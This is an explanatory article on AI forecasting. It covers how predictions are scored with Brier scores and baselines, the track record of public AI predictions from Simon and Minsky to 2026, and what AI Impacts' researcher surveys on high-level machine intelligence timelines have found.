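# Why AI progress is hard to forecast

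## What an AI forecast predicts and how it is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting means stating in advance what AI systems will be able to do, by what date and with what consequences. Researchers have published forecasts since the 1950s. For a long time these were mostly remarks in talks and articles that gave no probabilities, and nobody tallied them. More recently, research groups have collected forecasts through surveys, forecasting websites and tournaments with prizes. Most current forecasts concern large language models. Developers train these programs on very large amounts of text, after which the programs can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

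### Five targets

Forecasts about AI have five main kinds of target. One is the inputs to AI development: chips, electricity, money and compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Analysts count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In a hypothetical example, 10,000 chips that each run continuously at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

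Benchmark scores are another target. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Other forecasts predict dated milestones, which are events that either happen by a stated day or don't. The arrival of human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a separate target because people disagree about what would count. The last kind of target is AI's effects on the world, such as revenue, jobs and public opinion.

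*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human review, separates the moment a capability first exists from its deployment in products and from measurable change in society. Confusing these produces needless disputes. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. The lag for AI may be much shorter because software spreads faster than wiring, but nobody can infer it from a capability forecast. Inputs such as compute are easier to observe than capability, but Sarma and colleagues call them a crude guide because the same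 compute can yield systems of different ability.

A survey from the end of 2024 shows how much one group's accuracy can vary between targets. AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) counted 421 respondents after filtering. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research institute Epoch AI later compared their answers with what happened.

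| Target | Question | Value when people answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Best score on FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after a new model | 40% | 40.7% |
| Dated milestone | Will OpenAI raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high? | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Effect on the world | Combined annualized revenue of the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
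| Effect on the world | Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The same people were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but far too low on revenue and more than three times too high on public concern. Their accuracy on FrontierMath would have been a poor reason to trust their revenue forecast. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, which can't be scored yet.

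### Medians, intervals and growth curves

The median forecast is the middle one, with half the respondents giving a higher number and half a lower one. For one person's forecast of a date, the median is the year by which that person gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. People often misread this kind of median. Someone with a median of 2030 thinks the event is as likely to happen later or never as it is to happen by the end of 2030, so they are not proved wrong if it hasn't happened by then.

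A probability interval gives a range instead of a single value, and an 80% interval should contain the true value about eight times in ten. Epoch AI found that only 57.7% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the true value on the revenue question, compared with 87.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The revenue intervals were too narrow or badly placed that year. But all 111 were tested against the same outcome, so they are weaker evidence of the respondents' general habits than their number might suggest.

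Many quantities in AI grow exponentially, multiplying by a roughly constant factor in each period. The doubling time is how long such a quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 4 after one year, 64 after three and 1,024 after five. On an ordinary axis, its curve looks almost flat in the early years and very steep in the last, even though the growth rate never changed. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which multiplying by a given factor always covers the same distance, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose steepness gives the doubling time, and an upward bend means the growth rate has increased.

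A logarithmic scale also makes it easier to convert an error in size into an error in time. With hindsight, Epoch AI puts the three developers' combined annualized revenue at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so it grew roughly 4.8-fold in a year, doubling about every five months. If that growth was smooth, revenue passed the forecast $16 billion around the start of August. The forecast was therefore nearly half too low, or about five months behind.

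Benchmark percentages behave differently because they stop at 100. Scores tend to rise slowly, then steeply, then flatten as the top scores approach the maximum, which is called saturation. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, went from about 43% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in their scores, and rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated. Its index measures how closely the top scores bunch together, and they can also bunch at a low level, which the paper calls stagnation, so AI has not mastered all 29 tests. In either case, once the leading models are this hard to tell apart, a correct prediction of the next score carries little information about what the next model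 can do.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions comes from weather forecasting, where *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) describes it as one of the most widely used scores for forecasts of rain. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

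Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens. As an example of a good score, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.084 for the pooled forecast of users on the website Metaculus, over 568 settled questions.

Suppose Anna gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 40%, and it happens. Anna scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, so Ben did better, although both thought the event unlikely. If it had not happened, Anna would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.16. Over many questions where such events occur one time in ten, Anna averages 0.09 and Ben 0.18. If they occur four times in ten, Anna averages 0.33 and Ben 0.24. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, which is the formula's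 main attraction.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about a tenth of the events given 10% happen. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can achieve it without knowing much. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated but has told us nothing about who will be chosen. One who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else looks worse calibrated, yet plainly knows more. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, explains that this is possible because the score contains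 one term for calibration and another for resolution, which is roughly how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't.

### Why one surprise proves little

Even a good forecaster will sometimes get a score as bad as Anna's 0.81. If she makes twenty independent forecasts of 10% and every probability is exactly right, there is still an 88% chance that at least one of the twenty events occurs. Still, this event was four times as likely on Ben's view as on Anna's, so it should shift an onlooker's odds toward Ben by a factor of four. An onlooker who began at ten to one for Anna should now be at two and a half to one for Anna.

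Five such surprises on unrelated questions would multiply the odds by 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, which would be decisive. If all five had the same cause, they would multiply the odds only by four. AI forecasts fall between these cases because the answers to most of the questions depend on a handful of models. When OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, the best reported score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55.0% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. A forecaster who simply assumed fast progress would have scored better on most of them without any specific knowledge of mathematics or software.

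Forecasting platforms have the same difficulty with other subjects. In *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, Metaculus gives the example of 15 questions on which countries would confirm a strain of mpox. Many answers are yes if the disease spreads, and most are no if it stays contained. Metaculus proposes giving linked questions less weight, so that three logically related questions count as one and a half. Setting the weights involves judgement, and applying them moved one automated forecaster from 13th place to 6th. Metaculus concluded that considerable noise remains even with more than 100 questions.

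Prizes encourage forecasters to gamble. Paleka and colleagues point out that a contestant who wants to come first should bet everything on one outcome of a big uncertain event, such as an election, and answer all the dependent questions as if that outcome were settled. If the election is a toss-up, this strategy has a 50% chance of an excellent score and a 50% chance of failing completely. The winner may therefore be a lucky gambler, and a single good year on AI questions may also be due to luck.

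### Two baselines

A score also means little without knowing how hard the questions were. Paleka and colleagues calculate that for events with a 5% chance, a forecaster who says 5% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.0475. On even-odds questions, a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster's score therefore needs to be compared with the score of some simple rule on the same questions.

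Two rules serve as baselines for most AI questions. "No change" predicts that tomorrow's value will equal today's, and "the trend continues" extends the recent growth rate. Neither requires any knowledge of AI, so an expert who cannot beat them has added nothing to what anyone could predict from past figures.

Simple baselines, such as "no change" or a continued trend, can be surprisingly hard to beat. On public concern about technology, "no change" came much closer to the outcome than the survey's median forecast. It can also win on benchmarks. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that it reached only 74.5%. On revenue, "no change" did very badly, so the fair comparison is with the trend. Actual revenue was far higher than both the trend and the survey's median forecast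 of $16 billion, but which of the two came closer depends on the starting figure. Many respondents mentioned growth of two to three times a year. Tripling the $4.7 billion that the survey supplied gives $14.1 billion, which the median narrowly beats. But that starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Tripling the year-end figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which beats the median.

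People can disagree about a baseline's starting value and about which stretch of history should set its trend. FrontierMath, for example, was barely a month old when o3 arrived, so it had hardly any history to extend. It is therefore sensible to fix the baselines before the outcomes are known. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026), a study predicting which brands chatbots would name, did this for its main tests. To pass, its chosen method had to beat a constant, the overall rate and each brand's own past rate on two different scores.

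### Settling the question

Scoring a forecast requires knowing what happened, and unclear wording often makes that difficult. "Revenue" in the 2025 survey meant annualized revenue, a recent period scaled up to a year, and a respondent who read it as the total for 2025 would have given too low a number. Epoch AI doubts that many respondents did this, but most of the written explanations were too vague to tell. Scores also depend on the grading rules. The annual State of AI Report's own grading of its 69 past predictions gives a score of 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if partial hits earn half a point.

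The measure being forecast can also change before the forecast is scored. A July 2025 update changed most of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, so scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable. About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live web pages, which can change. Scores from different testers are not strictly comparable either. The 24% for o3 on FrontierMath was OpenAI's own figure, while the highest score in Epoch AI's records for that model is about 18.7%. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so there was no longer a rating to check.

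These problems are worst for human-level AI. Even the more technical term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has had two meanings: machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, and unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other definitions of AGI require matching the best experts, or reaching a given score on tests adapted from human psychology, while "transformative AI" is defined by an economic upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasting platforms avoid this dispute by writing concrete criteria that a moderator can check. Sarma and colleagues observe that this narrows what is being predicted and probably makes the predicted dates earlier, because narrower criteria are easier to meet. A platform could therefore resolve its AGI question as "yes" while researchers still disagree about whether AGI exists.

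## Public predictions by named people, 1958 to 2026

Early AI researchers predicted what machines would achieve by certain dates, but nobody agreed in advance how to judge whether the predictions had come true. The best-known predictions come from Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and the computer scientist Allen Newell. Simon delivered their joint speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and it appeared in print as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also predicted that by then computers would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements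 about them.

The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years after the deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The theorem prediction is harder to date because it depends on which result counts as important enough. In 1996, about 29 years after the deadline, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s. In May 2026, about 59 years after the deadline, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Fortune (2026) reported.

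Simon and Newell had evidence for their predictions. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints the passage in which they describe programs that proved mathematical theorems, learned to tell an O from an A, designed small electric motors to a customer's specifications and played a fair game of checkers. They admitted that there were still very few successful examples, but they expected similar methods to work on much larger problems. The methods failed to scale because of the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies at every step, so a program that does well on a small problem can be useless on a slightly longer one. In a game with 30 legal moves per turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 810,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead means checking about 656 billion.

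Some early researchers also believed that a machine able to play great chess would have the core of human intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found this view in a history of the field. It proved wrong when Deep Blue won at chess but could do almost nothing else. A forecaster in 1957 could have guessed the right year for the chess title and still been badly wrong about what it would mean.

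In his most quoted sentence, Simon predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence is usually dated to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (Simon, 1965), but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative ability. If machines are scarce and better than people at both accounting and digging, it makes sense to use them where their lead is larger and leave the other job to people. Simon's point about comparative advantage therefore doesn't weaken his prediction that machines would be able to do all the work, which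 they plainly couldn't in 1980.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He saw the beginnings of a general solution in programs that learned to play games, handled abstract mathematics and coped with some ordinary language. Even if a generation means thirty years, that deadline passed in 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good was more open about his uncertainty but no more accurate. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, to within a factor of 1.5. By 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for machines that could take over science. By 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which put his target 24 years away, compared with 20 in 1959.

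### The quotation Minsky disowned

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Other researchers told Darrach that this was somewhat wishful, and many asked for 15 years. Minsky may never have said it, though people still repeat the quotation as a classic failed forecast. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the words made up. Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project that Darrach was visiting, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also got easily checked facts wrong, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelling the name of the robot, Shakey. He describes it rolling from room to room in search of a block, but a historian whom Muehlhauser cites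 wrote that it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's denial isn't conclusive either, since he had a reputation to protect. He later claimed to have shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. It seems best to leave the quotation out of Minsky's record. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes the quotation without mentioning the dispute, and also gives Simon's sentence the later date.

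### Extrapolating from hardware

After the early deadlines passed, AI scientists became wary of giving dates. Muehlhauser worked with a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, and only three of them come from the years between 1971 and 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and all three rested on the growth of computing power. The method is simple. If the brain performs B operations per second, an affordable computer performs C, and computers double in speed every d years, then

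years until the computer matches the brain = d × log₂(B / C)

If computers have a thousandth of the brain's power and double in power every 18 months, they need about ten doublings, or 15 years, to match it. Errors in the estimate of the brain's power don't change the date much. If the brain is ten times as powerful as estimated, computers need only 3.3 more doublings, or five more years.

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10 trillion operations per second and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010 but had nothing like human abilities. Moravec extrapolated hardware progress well, but he wrongly assumed that once researchers had enough computing power, they would soon know how to turn it into intelligence.

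The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach the resulting 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by about 2019. The hardware was late. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2019 performed between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Unlike Moravec, Kurzweil allowed about another decade for the software. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation, so that part of his forecast isn't due yet.

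### Collections of predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 such forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The predictions had been gathered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and over a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates. In a 2014 sequel, they and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous cases, including Kurzweil's book and the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI research got its name. The three concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement alone.

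In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded the kind of argument behind each prediction, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. When AI Impacts grouped the forecasters by occupation, people working specifically on general AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may have known more, but people who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

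Forecasts may cluster at 15 to 25 years because such dates are close enough to interest readers but too far off to be checked soon. Good's three dates all fell in this range. The cluster may also reflect which forecasts were collected. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 forecasts (71%) to three sources: 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The futurists talked to one another regularly, so their 18 dates are worth much less than 18 independent opinions. Muehlhauser suspects that a search among machine-learning researchers would have found rather different forecasts. He also notes that the vast majority of early AI publications give no dates, so the widely quoted optimists may have been a minority.

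Websites that collect failures are more selective still. The falsified predictions that the Archive lists from 1958 to 2018 all overestimated how quickly AI would progress. This doesn't show that people nearly always overestimate AI, because the list would look the same if ten times as many people had underestimated it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had graded five, four as misses and one as a hit. Loud predictions are probably bolder than average, so these grades are weak evidence of how accurate AI researchers are in general.

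### Errors in both directions

| Speaker | Claim | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16 | By 2020, driverless rides only in parts of Phoenix | Too early |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning would beat radiologists within five years, so stop training them | The number of US radiologists grew | Too early about the profession |
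| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code in three to six months | Over 80% of one AI company's accepted code in May 2026 | Too early, if he meant all code |
| Eric Schmidt, April 2025 | AI would replace most programmers within a year | No large effect on employment by autumn 2026 | Too early |
| Gary Marcus, on a forecast of July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year were "pure fantasy" | AI disproved a famous conjecture in May 2026 | Too late |

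Urmson led Google's driverless-car project. His remark was partly a forecast and partly a goal his team was determined to achieve. The team's technology carried passengers without a driver in one city by roughly the date he had in mind, but he was wrong about how soon an ordinary teenager could rely on it.

Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, combined a claim about software with advice about careers. He added that it might take ten years, which most retellings leave out. The Ledger judges him by employment. It cites the Neiman Health Policy Institute, which counted 30,723 radiologists in the United States in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, a rise of 17.3%. These figures are strong evidence against the advice, because students who took it would have turned away from a profession that was short of people. They don't show whether software reads scans better than a radiologist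 does. Even if it does, radiologists could be busier than ever, since they also do other work and cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more scans.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made his claim at the Council on Foreign Relations and added that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months. The Ledger lists the claim as missed. In October 2025 Amodei said that 90% was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Much of the dispute is therefore about whose code he meant. His original words had no such limit, and a listener would naturally have taken them to mean programming in general. Even Anthropic's later figure, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), was over 80% of the code merged into its products and systems in May 2026. That figure leaves out throwaway scripts, so it needn't match the share of all code written.

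Amodei's company sells AI that writes code, which is a good reason to be cautious about his forecast, but we can't infer much from this about how far off he was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

Predictions that prove too conservative get less attention. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described one cause in 1963. He wrote that people extend the past in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so their forecasts are usually far too conservative. The journalist Dylan Matthews has admitted to this error. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews), he recalls meeting people who had staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important and thinking it was a pretty bad bet.

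The exchange between Schmidt and Marcus contains both kinds of error. In April 2025 Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and an investor in AI, gave a speech published as *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore* (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025). He said the industry believed that within a year AI would replace the vast majority of programmers and match the best graduate students in mathematics. In July, on the podcast Moonshots (2025), he said he himself thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year and world-class AI programmers within one or two. He argued that programming and mathematics have smaller vocabularies than human language and need no data from the physical world, so a system can keep practising for as long as it has electricity. On the same podcast he said that the dates people in San Francisco gave for superintelligence were probably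 off by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, dismissed the mathematics forecast as "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Ten months after the podcast, Marcus called the result on Erdős's conjecture "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026). A solution to an even more famous problem, on the equations of fluid flow, was claimed in September 2026, but Scientific American reported that some mathematicians may think it exploits a loophole in the problem's wording.

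Whether Schmidt was fully right depends on what counts as a world-class mathematician. The August 2026 Schneier on Security essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* accepts that AI produces stunning results but maintains that it is nowhere near as capable as an experienced academic mathematician. Even on that view, "pure fantasy" was much too strong. Marcus makes a better argument in a later post on X, where he objects that success on problems whose answers are easy to verify need not carry over to anything else, and that outsiders don't know how many attempts failed. Schmidt's failed forecast about programmers gives this argument some support, since he used the same reasoning for programming as for mathematics. But replacing programmers also requires employers to reorganise their work, so the forecast may have failed for reasons other than AI's capability.

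### Why capability and deployment dates come apart

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages that move at different speeds: inventing a method, building useful products, people first trying those products, and industries reorganising around them. A new model can double a benchmark score overnight, but before using it a hospital has to test it on its own patients, decide who is liable for mistakes, retrain staff and perhaps wait for a regulator. The more harm an error can do, the longer this takes. A system that is right 95% of the time may get an excellent score but save little labour because someone has to check every answer. On this account, Hinton and Urmson went wrong by predicting deployment dates from trends in capability.

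Critics, including the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, answer that AI faces fewer of these obstacles than electricity or the car did, because people already own the phones and computers they need and employees can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer's approval. These critics also argue that the most important use of AI may be inside AI companies. If a company can use its own models to speed up its research, AI capabilities can improve faster before hospitals and factories have changed.

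Both sides have some evidence so far. The AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was almost twice what forecasters had expected a year earlier, so paying customers arrived very fast. But the writer Richard Hanania, who accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement were right, says their success makes the lack of disruption to growth and jobs more puzzling. Narayanan and Kapoor would not find it puzzling, since they expect the economic effects to take decades. However, a much faster change would also start with a few years of small effects, so it is too early to tell which account is right.

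### A forecaster that grades itself

A fairer test is to grade every prediction on a list fixed in advance, including the dull ones. The annual State of AI Report comes closer to this than the collections do. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them without changing the wording. By the report's own grading, the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The latest batch did worst on full hits, with 2 out of 10, although 5 more were partly right.

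The report attributes its misses mainly to timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This had not happened a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 it predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which also happened later than predicted. In other misses, the report identified the right trend but named the wrong company.

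In an analysis of the report's earlier predictions, which gave half credit for partial hits, predictions about the AI industry scored 75% and those about research 63%, compared with 44% for hardware and 38% for both investment and geopolitics. Outsiders may find it easier to foresee what researchers will build than what governments and dealmakers will do. But the geopolitics score is based on only four predictions. If one of the two misses had been a hit, the score would have been 63%, the same as for research.

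The report's staff also choose the questions and grade the predictions. They publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can dispute it, but they attach no probabilities to the predictions. A failed prediction that they thought was 55% likely therefore counts the same as one they were sure of, and nobody can calculate a Brier score. Many of the predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, so the "no change" baseline might have had a higher hit rate.

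## Surveys of AI researchers, checked against events

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the largest series of its kind. Unlike the staff of the State of AI Report, its respondents must give probabilities in answer to questions they didn't choose. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not they had ever made a forecast. The first two rounds drew on two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round added three more conferences and a journal.

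The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had run a smaller survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. However, 72 of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on general AI, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. The median date among those 29 was 2050.

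AI Impacts uses the stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. It asks a separate random group a similar question about every occupation.

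| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for every task (HLMI) | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. It also recalculates the 2022 date for HLMI, which AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave as 2059. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The round's 10% response rate counts all 2,052 replies, including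 those from people AI Impacts had invited by mistake and later removed.

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in one year and another five in the next. The obvious explanation for the 13-year shift is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round also surveyed researchers from a wider set of venues, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect from this change.

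Most people invited to these surveys never answer. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could compare, but people with the same job and nationality can still differ in how seriously they take the question. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. A bias could also run the other way, because Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues on the list. The mix of respondents matters because forecasts differ between groups. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did.

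### From three answers to one curve

Respondents also estimate when particular tasks will become feasible for AI. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year if it chose to. The 2023 list had 39 tasks, including folding laundry, building a payment website from scratch and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. Each person answered for four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

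Half the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and state how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half receive three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and state the probability for each. Either way, each respondent supplies three points on a graph of probability against time. AI Impacts fits a smooth rising curve to each respondent's points, using a standard formula called the gamma distribution, then averages the curves year by year. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

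Respondents don't see the curves fitted to their answers, and those curves can misrepresent them. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and pointed out that a gamma curve can always pass through two points but not always through three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three points exactly made almost no difference to the overall result, so the crude fitting isn't a serious problem.

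AI Impacts averages respondents' probabilities because averaging their years would give absurd results. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of automating every occupation in 70 years, but a few people entered such large numbers that the mean was about 784,000 years. However, the mean probability can be far from every respondent's view. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%.

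Adamczewski found that respondents formed two large clusters when asked how likely it was that every occupation would be automated by 2080 or 2100, one near zero and the other near certainty. The mean can therefore pass 50% in a year when few respondents think the chance is near 50%. He prefers the median, which gives a narrower spread of dates, but has very low confidence that it is better than the mean.

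Adamczewski's most useful change was to show how much the respondents disagree. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Earlier graphs had a band around the average curve that showed only how precisely the survey had measured the average. The band was thin because the survey had thousands of respondents, but a casual reader could easily take it for the range of opinion. The researchers may not know how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much their views on HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

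### Questions that ought to have the same answer

The forecast year for HLMI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, answers from people who were given probabilities and asked for years implied a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years away, while answers from people who were given years and asked for probabilities implied a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. The raw answers show the same mismatch. The median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked when the chance would reach 50%, but only 30% when they were asked for the chance within 20 years.

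AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. The published date of 2047 therefore combines answers 17 years apart, a wider gap than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The shift is still real, because each round used both versions. Even the later 2023 answer was nearer than the combined 2022 answer, which was 37 years away.

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is much larger, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't do. The two dates should therefore be close together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether the researchers really expected AI that could do everything better than people, followed by several generations in which the world carried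 on as normal. The two questions went to different, randomly chosen groups, so perhaps no individual researcher expects this, though both groups should hold roughly the same range of views.

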